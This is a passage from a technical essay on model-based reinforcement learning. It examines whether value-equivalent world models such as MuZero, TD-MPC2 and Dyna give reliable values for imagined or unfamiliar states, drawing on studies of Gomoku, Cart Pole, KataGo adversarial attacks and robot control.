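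In 2021, Grimm and colleagues tried to make MuZero's model accurate for more policies by storing past policies and training the model on their values too. This raised the median score across 57 Atari games, which suggests that MuZero's standard loss leaves out something useful. Jinke He and colleagues later measured directly how well MuZero's model evaluates policies it was not trained on.

### Recovering the dynamics from values

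Related work examines how much of an environment's dynamics can be determined from its values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal. The best achievable value of a cell is $\gamma^d$, where d is its distance from the goal. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, every cell three steps away has a value of 0.729. The value of a move shows whether it brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of the equally distant cells it leads to.

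This depends on ties in value between cells, though. If every cell also gave a slightly different random reward, almost surely no two cells would have the same value, and the value of a move would identify the cell it leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, exact action values for almost any single reward function are enough to determine the dynamics. If the values contain errors, recovery fails in the worst case once the error reaches half the smallest difference between cells' values.

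Gomoku is deterministic, but many of its positions have the same value. Every finished position that Black has won has a value of 1, so a model could merge them all into one hidden state without making any error in the values.

Stochastic environments need more reward functions, because the value of an action is an average over several possible next states. In general, Letcher and colleagues require at least as many reward functions as there are states. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, and these are known, N − 1 generic reward functions are enough. The button game, with three candidate rooms and two sets of prizes, fits this rule. Adding more policies does not remove the need for more reward functions. With four or more states and only one reward function, some environments have dynamics that remain ambiguous even given the values of every policy at every discount factor.

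They also bound the effect of errors in the values. In one case, the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal, and each goal pays only in a single state. If the errors in an action's values add up to at most ε over all goals, the errors in its recovered transition probabilities add up to at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

for ε below 0.5. This is about 0.04 for an ε of 0.01 but 0.5 for an ε of 0.1, so the values have to be quite accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

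In practice, recovery worked with far fewer goals than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues used P-learning, which holds an agent's action values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until it is consistent with them. In a four-rooms task, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery in the deterministic version, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

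In another experiment, an agent learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm, Reacher, to four fingertip positions. The agent's values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on three new tasks. One of these was to reach a target joint velocity, although the original goals depended only on position.

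Here the values were inaccurate but the dynamics were almost exact, the reverse of what one might expect from Gomoku. This may be because P-learning compares the values of successive states, so errors that affect both in the same way partly cancel.

In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents evidently encoded similar models, but the close agreement suggests that the models share errors, which could come from the network design or from P-learning itself.

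These agents learned action values without a world model, and P-learning had access to the true states and the reward functions. MuZero's hidden states are not labeled with the real states they represent, so P-learning would not apply to them directly.

### Recovering the dynamics from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can recover the transition probabilities of an environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, without using the agent's values.

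Suppose the player in the button game could return to the hall after each press. She must press the button 100 times, and her first action commits her to one of two goals, landing in G at most k times or landing in G more than k times. A competent player picks "more than k" if k is 10 and "at most k" if k is 90. She switches when k is around 50, so an observer can infer that the probability of G is about one half.

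The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, whose probabilities stay fixed and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must act deterministically. For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

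$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a P of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.053. For a P of 0.01, it is about 0.01, as large as the probability, so the agent may know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the next step, its behaviour can reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

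The test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. In the earlier example, the error bound rises from 0.053 to about 0.079. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes, and shows that competence on a much smaller family of goals is enough.

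A model can thus give accurate values for one task and still misrepresent much of the dynamics, but accurate values or competent behaviour across many tasks leave little room for such errors. MuZero learns one game at a time with one reward function, so these theorems do not imply that its model is faithful. They matter more for anyone who hopes to reuse a value-equivalent model for new goals. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent plans with it.

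### Imagined states outside the theory

Value equivalence compares two operators at the states of the environment. Many of the states that MuZero imagines are not among them.

In the button game, H was a real room, so the condition also applied to whatever the model predicted there. Suppose a network instead produces a hidden state that matches no room and gives it a value of 0.5. The prediction for the button is still correct, but the condition does not restrict what the model predicts for a second action taken from that state. MuZero's loss does restrict it, for up to five imagined steps along action sequences in the training data.

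*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows how badly this approach can fail even in a deterministic environment. The agent chooses left or right at each of H steps, but only the last choice affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model keeps track of the whole sequence and predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for choosing right every time. Training data collected with random choices exposes the error only if it includes a run in which every choice was right. With 20 steps, this happens about once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs would have roughly a 1% chance of including one. A planner that relies on the model will choose right every time and receive a reward of 0.

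The agent in this example has tried both actions many times in every real state. The error remains because the model's states record a history that the real states do not contain. Jiang's version of the loss even unrolls the model to the end of each run, which in a long game is much further than MuZero's five steps.

In Gomoku, the objection applies fully to placing a stone on an occupied point in mid-game, because there is no true update for the model to match. It does not apply after the game ends if the final state is absorbing, and a perfectly value-equivalent model would then keep the right value forever. The theory can therefore explain how a model could give correct values past the end without representing the board correctly, but it does not predict that a network trained on five-step sequences will do so, or that the values will stay correct for ten moves.

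### Miscalibrated losses in stochastic environments

A second objection concerns the training loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a loss calibrated if minimising it also minimises the error of interest, here the error in the expected value. They prove that losses of MuZero's type are not calibrated when the model is stochastic, that is, when it draws its next state at random.

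The reason is that the loss compares one state drawn from the model with one state that really occurred. On average, the squared difference between their values is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_{P}(V)$$

The first term is the error that matters. The last is the environment's randomness, which is the same for every model. The middle term penalises the model for being random, even when the environment is random too.

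Suppose the button leads to G, which has a prize of 1, with probability 0.6, and otherwise to E, which has a prize of 0. The model's only adjustable parameter is the probability of G. The correct model has an average loss of 0 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, while a model in which the button always leads to G has a loss of 0.16 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.40. Training therefore favours the second model, which gives a press an undiscounted value of 1 instead of 0.6, and more data would not correct this error.

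MuZero's model is deterministic, so it has no variance for the loss to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues find that the loss is calibrated in this case, even if the environment is stochastic. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic hidden-state model can exactly predict the expected value one step ahead. The model that always leads to H is a small example of this.

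But an average can be right for one policy and wrong for another, as a second example from Jiang shows. An action leads to state A or state C with equal chance. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse. A wrong model predicts that the action always leads to state B, where both directions give 0.5. With data from random choices, the true model has an average loss of 1/2 and the wrong one only 1/4. The wrong model is deterministic and gives the correct value for random choices. If the policy changes but the reward stays the same, an agent that checks which state it has reached can get 1 every time, while the model still predicts 0.5.

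For stochastic models, Voelcker and colleagues estimate the unwanted variance from several samples of the model and subtract it from the loss. They recommend training the value function separately, because the correction makes the values right on average but not for each state. In 1,000 randomly generated small environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error unless the environment was almost deterministic. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-type loss on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs.

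Their analysis also gives an argument for the view that only value matters. Many recent agents add a loss term that trains each imagined state to match the encoding of the real one, like the state-consistency loss that Guei and colleagues used for Atari. In a stochastic environment, a deterministic model trained this way predicts the average of the possible encodings, and the value of that average can differ from the average value of the states. Suppose the two possible next states are equally likely and have the encodings −1 and 1, and the value network squares its input. Both states are worth 1, but a model trained to match their encodings predicts 0, which the network wrongly values at 0.

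Even so, Voelcker and colleagues needed a state-matching term to make any progress on the humanoid tasks. Such a term lets the model learn meaningful transitions before the value estimates are useful, which helps most when rewards are rare.

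## The view that values hold only near the training data

The proofs about value equivalence apply to models that have fully met their training objective, and sceptics doubt that real networks come close. A network learns values from the states and action sequences in its training data, and the loss does not constrain its output elsewhere. A planner could then trust the value of an imagined state only if the state resembles that data. This is a problem because planning is meant to find good courses of action that the agent has not yet tried.

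The Gomoku result may be consistent with this view. MuZero's training treats a finished game as lasting forever, so an unroll that starts at the final position continues for five steps past the end, with the game's result as the value target at each step. If Guei and colleagues trained their model in the same way, about half of the ten accurate moves were of a kind that appeared in training, although the test reached them after a much longer unroll.

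### How well MuZero's model evaluates a policy

He and colleagues tested how reliable MuZero's model is away from its training data. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 in a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 in Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points during training. All three environments are deterministic and the agent observes everything it needs, so neither chance nor missing information can explain the errors.

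They measured the reward-sum error, the gap between predicted and real rewards over a sequence of actions. They began with the easiest case, in which the model evaluates the agent's own behaviour policy from states that this policy visits. The longest horizon was the number of steps they unrolled the model during training, ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments. The policy, states and unroll length in this test all matched the model's training. He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. Full value equivalence is a strict standard, and a planner could still work despite small errors of this kind.

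The errors were larger for unfamiliar action sequences, meaning those the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. From each sampled state, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (2⁸ = 256 sequences, because it has two actions) and of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank. The trend appeared in every environment and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic and so tried fewer alternatives.

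No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so errors about them might do little harm. He and colleagues therefore also tested policies worth finding, using the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which were usually better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

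Such an error could arise in Cart Pole, where every step with the pole upright earns 1 point. Suppose an early agent has never saved the pole from a certain tilt, and the pole always falls after six steps in its data. A later policy catches the pole and earns 10 points in ten steps. The early model may still predict 6 points for the later policy's actions, because every similar situation in its data ended in a fall. A planner using this model would not favor the actions that save the pole, and looking further ahead would not help. He and colleagues also measured how much such errors limit the search.

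### Predicted rewards and the value network

These findings and the Gomoku result can both be true because the two studies evaluate different outputs. He et al. test the dynamics network's reward predictions over at most ten steps, while Guei et al. compare the value v with the outcome of the game.

A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Suppose that a point arrives at the fifth step and the model predicts it at the sixth. With a discount of 0.99, the reward-sum error over five steps is about 0.96, almost the whole point. But the predicted return over the whole future is off by only about 0.01, because the point is just one step late. In Pong, Guei and colleagues found regular spikes in the reward error, which they attributed to the model predicting points at the wrong time. The drift error of the value also spiked, so the problem affected v to some extent.

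The tasks also differ in how much actions affect the result. After a Gomoku game has ended, every further move leads to the same result, so confusing one move with another cannot make the model's values wrong. In Cart Pole, the return depends on the agent's actions, and planning requires the model to tell good sequences from bad ones. Correct values after the end of a game therefore do not address the sceptics' main worry, which is about untried plans while the result is still open.

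However, MuZero's search uses v at every new node, and He and colleagues did not measure v. The reward and the value are both predicted from the same hidden state, so a state that gives bad reward predictions may well give a bad value too, but the experiments did not test this. He and colleagues also limit their conclusions to MuZero without extra losses, which excludes the Gomoku model because it had a reconstruction loss. They suggest that losses for reconstruction or state consistency might help a model generalise when data is scarce.

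### Positions from early training

Guei and colleagues themselves provide evidence for the sceptics, and this time it covers the value network. Besides 500 recent games, they examined 500 from the first rounds of self-play, when the network had barely learned to play. Training used the latest 40,000 games for board games and the latest million frames for Atari, so the final network had long stopped training on positions from those first rounds.

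The decoder did worse on these early positions in all five games, even when the hidden state came straight from the real observation. It blurred or left out several bricks in Breakout, ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. Guei and colleagues then unrolled the model, both from five steps earlier and from the start of the game, and measured the errors in the hidden states, policies, values and Atari rewards. The errors were generally larger for the early games than for the recent ones.

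Reconstruction and value became worse together for the early positions, which are legal but look unlike the network's current play. After the end of a Gomoku game, the reconstruction failed first, although those illegal positions follow on from familiar games. If the two experiments are comparable, a state's similarity to the training data is a better guide than its legality to whether its value can be trusted.

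The early and recent games are not fully comparable, though. For the early games, Guei and colleagues measured the drift error, which does not show whether the unrolled or the encoded value is wrong, and the encoded value may be no better on an unfamiliar position. One-sided games could also account for part of the gap. If one player leads clearly for most of a recent game, the value stays near 1 or −1 and changes little, while the value of an early game with no clear leader may hover around 0 and shift with every stone. Comparing both sets of values with the game results would help, although the result of a game between two near-random players is hard for any network to predict.

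Those who want a model to preserve only value can reply that the trained agent does not need correct values for positions it no longer reaches, so the network should use its capacity elsewhere. This reply holds only if errors at those positions do not affect the values of positions the agent does reach.

### Hallucinated values

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe how a wrong value can spread from a state that the agent never visits to states that it does. They study Dyna, a family of methods dating from 1990 in which the agent updates its values with both real and imagined steps. The agent stores an action value Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. For an imagined step, it moves Q(s,a) towards the target

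$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the reward and next state that the model predicts.

A small error can lead the model to predict a state that the agent can never reach. The value function still returns a number for this state, but the number depends only on how the network was initialised and how it generalises from other states. The update then moves the value of the real state towards this arbitrary number, and the agent chooses its actions accordingly. Because the agent can never visit the imagined state and discover the mistake, real experience never corrects the value there. Rarely visited states cause a milder form of the problem.

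Aminmansour and colleagues call these values hallucinated. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of imagined states makes it harder for the agent to learn a good policy.

Aminmansour and colleagues first tested this idea in Borderworld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a goal in the centre. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The grid is surrounded by a border that the agent cannot enter. A network that has learned that a step west reduces the x coordinate by one would probably apply the same rule at the edge and predict that the agent walks into the border. Aminmansour and colleagues built this one mistake into an otherwise perfect model and initialised all values to 1.

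With a discount of 0.9, a cell next to the border and 20 steps from the goal has a true value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. An imagined step from there into the border has the target 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so walking into the wall soon looks more than six times as good as walking to the goal. A neighbouring cell that leads to this one then gets a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the error spreads inwards. Each time the agent actually bumps into the wall, the value drops a little, but the next imagined step raises it again.

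The experiment compared several versions of Dyna. Some simulate forwards from a real state and update its value towards that of an imagined successor. Others use a model that runs backwards, predicting which earlier state could have led to the present one. One of these, multi-step predecessor Dyna, was new. However long its backward run gets, it always uses the real state where the run began as the target, so it never updates a real state towards an imagined one. A simpler control version simulates only one step backwards, which also prevents such updates.

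The agents ran for 250,000 steps, with 30 runs for each version. Both protected versions learned to collect far more reward than the three unprotected ones, which improved slightly at first and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, the unprotected agents assigned high values to the real cells along the border, although there was no reward nearby, and were walking towards the wall.

Borderworld shows that hallucinated values can ruin an agent, but not how often they do, because Aminmansour and colleagues introduced the error deliberately and chose high starting values. They therefore repeated the comparison in Cart Pole, Puddleworld (a navigation task) and Catcher (catching falling objects). This time a neural network learned the model from 100,000 real steps, and the starting values were random.

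In Catcher and Puddleworld, all three unprotected versions did worse than Q-learning, which uses the same kind of update but no model, so learning from imagined experience hurt their performance overall. Multi-step predecessor Dyna did best, and it still did best in both environments when the agents kept training their models during the task.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Two of the unprotected versions beat Q-learning in Cart Pole, while the protected one-step version did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that one-step updates spread information about rewards too slowly there. Multi-step updates spread it faster, which helps whether or not any values are hallucinated, so part of the new method's success may be unrelated to the hypothesis. The benchmark experiments recorded scores but not the errors in the values, which would have distinguished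 the two explanations.

More training in the real environment mainly helps correct values that are too high, because they lead the agent to states the model gets wrong. If a value is too low, the agent avoids the state and collects no data there, so both the model and the value stay wrong.

MuZero's training targets include no imagined values in board games, but in Atari they include the search's estimate, so a wrong value deep in the tree can affect the training of a real state. MuZero also trains the values of imagined states for a few steps along recorded actions, a safeguard that the versions of Dyna that update only real states lack. DreamerV3's critic learns mainly from imagined runs and gives less weight to real recorded ones, so it may be more vulnerable than MuZero to errors in imagined values.

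Defenders of value preservation have a good answer to Borderworld in particular. When the agent bumps into the wall, it stays in a cell worth about 0.14, while the model predicts a border cell with a value of 1. A value-aware loss would register a squared error of about 0.75 and push the model away from this prediction, more strongly the more inflated the border's value is. A loss on the predicted position would treat the mistake like any other one-cell error. But the value-aware loss can correct only predictions for steps that appear in the data, and a planner may simulate many others.

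### Wrong values on exact boards

Programs like AlphaZero search with the exact rules of the game, so every position in their search tree is correct. If errors in imagined states were the main cause of wrong values, these programs should rarely misjudge a position. The best-known counterexample is the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and its network estimates the chance of winning from each position and guides a tree search.

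Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, only to beat KataGo with legal moves. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary won by creating a type of position in which KataGo makes serious blunders, rather than by playing well, and human amateurs could beat it.

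Because the boards in the search were exact, the error must come from the network's values or its first guesses at good moves, and even an enormous search did not correct it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, conclude that leading Go programs fail to represent a feature that human amateurs learn easily. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions. This fits the sceptics' view, since these are ordinary legal positions that training covered poorly.

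More training data did not fully close the gap for KataGo. Its developer started adding training games that began from positions of this type, at first 0.08% of all games and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo then defended well against the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 56% of its games against a May 2024 KataGo network that had this extra training and searched 65,536 positions per move.

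They also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The final defender lost few games to the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, still won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. A vision transformer, which has a different network architecture, had the same weakness.

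The network's training did not carry over to the new attacks, even though they look much like the old ones to a human player and are no harder to answer. Nearness to the training data therefore cannot be judged by how similar positions look to people. This makes the sceptics' claim harder to use as a practical rule, because nobody can tell by looking at a position whether the network's value for it is reliable.

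The KataGo results also support the other view, because they show that exact states are not enough for correct values. A learned model that imagined boards perfectly would have had the same weakness. The two views are compatible here, since a state's faithfulness can matter less than sceptics of value-only models often assume, while the amount of relevant training data matters as much as they say.

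The errors that this kind of attack exploits can also mislead an agent without opponents, because its planner searches for the actions with the highest estimated value, and some of these values are high only by mistake.

### Overestimated values in continuous control

Researchers have measured this problem in TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots. It has no decoder. It learns to predict rewards, values and the encoding of the next state, so unlike MuZero it has a state-matching loss. To choose an action, it imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each one by

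$$G = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r_h + \gamma^H\, \hat V(z_H)$$

The first term adds up the predicted rewards, and the second is the estimated value of the last imagined state $z_H$. The robot carries out the plan's first action and then plans again. $H$ is usually 3, so $\hat V$ has to account for almost everything that happens later.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the estimated values with the returns that the same policy really earned, averaged over 100 episodes. They did this for three training runs on each of four tasks:

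| Task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (a one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The values were too high, and in the difficult tasks they did not approach the true returns during training. If the percentages are relative to the true return, the last estimate is more than 22 times too high. Lin and colleagues measured these values at the real starting states of episodes, without any imagined steps. The errors are therefore in the value function itself, and a more faithful dynamics network would not directly remove them.

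Lin and colleagues trace the errors to a mismatch between two policies. TD-MPC2 trains a policy network together with a value function that estimates the policy's return. But the planner chooses the actions in the real environment, and it usually does better than the policy network. The training data therefore contains few examples of the actions whose values the agent has to learn.

They illustrate this with a small graph that has two final states, one of which the value function overrates. From a starting point on the left, the planner looks one step ahead, finds the better route and earns 10. It never visits the overrated state, so it never corrects that state's value. When the agent later starts on the right, the wrong value leads it to the worse final state. An agent that followed its values without planning would have visited the overrated state early and corrected the error.

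Good planning can thus preserve errors in the value function by steering around them. Lin and colleagues also prove that planning reduces the damage such errors can do. Leaving aside errors in the model and in the optimisation, if the estimates are within ξ of the best achievable values, the loss in performance is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\xi$$

With a discount of 0.99, the bound is 198ξ for a planner that looks one step ahead and about 65ξ for one that looks three steps ahead. Even the smaller bound is too loose to guarantee anything when the error is several hundred percent.

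To reduce the overestimation, Lin and colleagues kept the policy network close to the actions the planner had taken, which required changing fewer than ten lines of code. The overestimation shrank considerably on all four tasks, and the average score on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled. Scores also improved on the dog tasks but stayed about the same on simpler humanoids. A version that only copied the planner's actions did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it. Values became more accurate when the policy stayed near the data, as the sceptics would predict.

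*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the planner relies on the values of a weaker policy. To avoid this, its method, BMPC, trains the policy network to imitate the planner. Such values can overestimate the policy network's return while underestimating the planner's. For example, if the network earns 100 and the planner earns 400, a value of 300 is three times the network's return and a quarter below the planner's.

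Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, later repeated the comparison for TD-MPC2 on Dog Run and found a smaller gap, which changed from an overestimate to an underestimate. They suspect that the cause is more complicated than a steady upward bias. In a much simpler task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, a Dreamer agent's predicted returns were close to the real ones. Learned values evidently do not always have large errors, and the worst published cases all come from robots with many joints.

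Spieler and Behnke also ran an experiment that closely resembles the one with MuZero's early models, but it tests the value function directly. They measured how well other agents' value functions predicted the returns of the strong policy that BMPC had learned for Dog Run. A TD-MPC2 agent trained without the planner greatly underestimated those returns. An agent trained with the planner had much smaller errors and was fairly accurate for episodes with low returns. Its training had presumably covered more of the relevant states and actions.

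Disagreement between value networks may help detect some of these errors in advance. Spieler and Behnke trained five value networks for BMPC and measured how much their estimates differed. Episodes with more disagreement tended to have larger value errors, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.68 depending on how the agent chose its actions (1 would mean identical rankings). But five networks can also agree on a wrong value, especially if they learned from the same data.

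The best defence of the value-preservation view is that a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. If every value were three times too high, the planner would still rank the final states of its plans correctly, and its only error would be to give those values too much weight against the predicted rewards. This may help explain how TD-MPC2 can control a trotting dog despite a value error of 231%. But the defence does not apply to the agent that trained without the planner on Dog Run. Its value function gave nearly the same estimate for every episode of the stronger policy, whether the real return was high or low, so it did not rank the episodes correctly either.

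## What the value estimate depends on

MuZero's values for finished Gomoku games stayed correct for about ten moves, so something in the hidden state must still have indicated the winner. It could be a record of the result, or the winning row in a form the decoder no longer reconstructs correctly. But the network may also have been trained to output these values. If training covered states after the end of a game, with the result as their value target, correct values would be no more surprising there than in mid-game.

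### Value targets after the last move

When a five-step unroll starts near the end of a recorded game, it can run past the last move, and the programmer has to decide what target, if any, the remaining steps get. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat final states as absorbing during training, so that the network learns to predict the same value however far the search goes past the end, but this description is consistent with two different targets.

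In the standard theory, an absorbing final state gives no further reward, so its value is 0. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the result of a board game as a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the final step. Read strictly, this means all the reward comes before the game is over, and the value is 0 from then on. However, their formula for board games sets the value target to the final reward at every step of the unroll. If Black has won, the value for Black then stays at 1, which counts as "the same value" just as a permanent 0 does.

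In ipsec's copy of DeepMind's *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, the final position has a value target of 0, and the last move keeps its reward as a separate target. MuZero Unplugged is a later version of MuZero that can learn entirely from stored games, and this copy of the pseudocode has settings only for Atari. Suppose a programmer used the same rule for a Gomoku game that Black wins. From Black's point of view and without a discount, the position before the last move has a value target of 1, the last move has a reward target of 1, and the final position has a value target of 0. The search adds the predicted reward to the value of the next state, so the winning move scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the search still favors that move.

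A comment in this code describes all states past the end as absorbing, but training stops at the final position. If an unroll starts two moves before the end, the code prepares targets for six states but has only two recorded actions to feed to the dynamics network. The network therefore makes only three predictions, the last for the final position, and the loss ignores the other three targets. The value even one move past the end thus depends on how the network generalises.

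A third option is to mask the steps after the end, or leave them out of the loss. This is the default with recorded data, because a game record contains nothing after the last move. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) covers a version of MuZero for environments with chance events. In its replay code, each training sample is a plain slice of a recorded game. A slice taken near the end is shorter, and a programmer who wants targets past the end has to add them separately.

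### The rule behind the Gomoku models

It is unclear which of these rules the Gomoku models used. Guei and colleagues give the result z as the value target for board games and unroll five steps, but they do not say what happens when fewer than five moves remain. Wu and colleagues describe MiniZero, the framework used for the models, as unrolling along sequences from stored games, but they do not cover this case either. Both groups have released their code, so reading the function that builds the training targets would settle the question.

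The published results do count against one of the rules, the value target of 0. Under that rule, the squared error against the result should jump to about 1 as soon as somebody wins, but the values stayed close to the result, both in the example search tree and on average over the 500 test games.

The target of 0 would also make little sense for board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward error out of the loss for these games, so nothing trains the network to predict a reward for the winning move. Without that reward, a value of 0 after the end would make a win look like a draw. Guei and colleagues plot reward errors for their Atari games but not for Go or Gomoku, which suggests their board-game models did not predict rewards either.

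That leaves the game's result as the target, or no target at all. The policy priors in the search tree are weak evidence that there was a target. At the four published nodes after Black's win, the priors are not far above what an even spread over the board would give. The search tries the move with the highest prior first at a new node, so if the published nodes include such first choices, the network's policy after a win must be close to flat. A programmer who adds targets past the end of the game needs some policy target there, and an even spread is an obvious choice.

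Four nodes are a small sample, though. A network not trained on finished games might also produce a flat policy, because no move in a finished game resembles a good one.

### What each rule predicts

| Value target past the end | Expected error just after the end | What correct values at step ten would mean |
|---|---|---|
| the result of the game | low for at least four or five steps | the network extends a lesson from training to about twice the distance |
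| none (masked) | depends entirely on generalisation, with no reason for a change at step five | the network generalises from positions in which the game was still going on or had just ended |
| 0 | about 1 from the start | the network contradicts its training |

If the value target for states past the end of a game was the game's result, the network was trained on it many times. Suppose a game lasts 35 moves and training starts its five-step unrolls equally often from each of the 36 positions, including the final one. Five of these starting positions lead to a target one step past the end, and only one leads to a target five steps past it. The Gomoku model trained for 60,000 steps with 512 samples each, or about 31 million samples. About 4.3 million of them would include a state one step past the end, about 850,000 would include a state five steps past it, and none would include a state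 six steps past it. If unrolls never started from the final position, the targets would stop four steps past the end.

MuZero applies the same dynamics network at every step, so the network does not need to learn each distance separately, and going from five steps to ten is a modest extension. If the network has learned that a finished game stays finished after one more move, it can apply this repeatedly. A network that had learned this perfectly would stay correct for all 100 moves, so the errors further out show that MuZero's network learned it only approximately.

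The test also went further beyond training because it unrolled the model from the opening position, whereas training never goes more than five steps from a real board. Even the first move past the end was therefore unlike anything in training, and the error there is some evidence of how well the model had tracked the game.

The result would be more impressive if the steps after the end of a game had been masked in training. The network would still have learned to associate a row of five with a win, because the final positions of games would have had a target. But no training example would have taught it to keep that value after another stone, so ten correct moves would be a side effect of how it represents a win.

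Training targets past the end of a game also require actions, but the game record has none after that point. The programmer could feed the dynamics network random moves, which would train it to ignore any move made after the end. Using a dummy action that never occurs in play would train it much less on how to handle the ordinary moves that a search tries after the end. Two implementations could therefore use the game's result as the target and still behave differently in the test.

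### A result carried separately from the board

Guei and colleagues infer from the value network's accurate outputs that information about the outcome passes correctly through the unrolled states. They do not identify which part of the hidden state contains this information.

In the simplest mechanism, some feature of the hidden state would indicate who won, and the dynamics network would copy that feature forward while the rest of the state decays. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on these models. It is plausible partly because recording the winner takes much less information than recording the board. If there are no draws, the winner is a single bit. A board with 225 points, each black, white or empty, can take up to about 357 bits. The actual figure for positions after 35 moves is lower but still far above one bit.

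Training could also treat the decoder and the value network differently. The decoder's loss compares the decoded board with a real observation, and there are no observations after a game ends. Unless the code repeats the final board as a target, the decoder learns nothing about those states. If the value target there is the game's result, the value network learns to predict that result for up to five steps past the end. This difference in training would then explain a blurred board with a correct value.

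A small calculation shows how such a feature could work for ten moves and then fail. Suppose one number c in the hidden state is 1 if Black has won and −1 if White has won, and the value network simply outputs c. If each pass through the dynamics network shrinks c by 2%, the value after k steps past a Black win is $0.98^k$, and the squared error is

$$\left(1 - 0.98^k\right)^2$$

The error is about 0.03 after ten steps, 0.40 after 50 and 0.75 after 100. The value fades smoothly towards neutral without switching to the other player, so the error never exceeds 1. An average error clearly above 1 would therefore rule out simple fading and mean that the value had switched to the wrong player in many games.

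This fading could simply be a side effect of rescaling. Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale the hidden state so that its numbers run from 0 to 1. If an unrelated number grows at every step, rescaling squeezes the others closer together, including the one that distinguishes a Black win from a White win.

There are at least two alternatives to this hypothesis. One is that the network might keep enough of the winning row to recognise it again at every step, even though the decoded board looks blurred. The value would then still depend on the board, or on the five stones in that row. The value at node F fits this explanation less well because it still favoured Black after White's late row, unless the hidden state barely represented White's last stone.

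The other rival explanation is that the network carries forward its last estimate of who was ahead. That player usually wins, so the two explanations predict the same values in most games.

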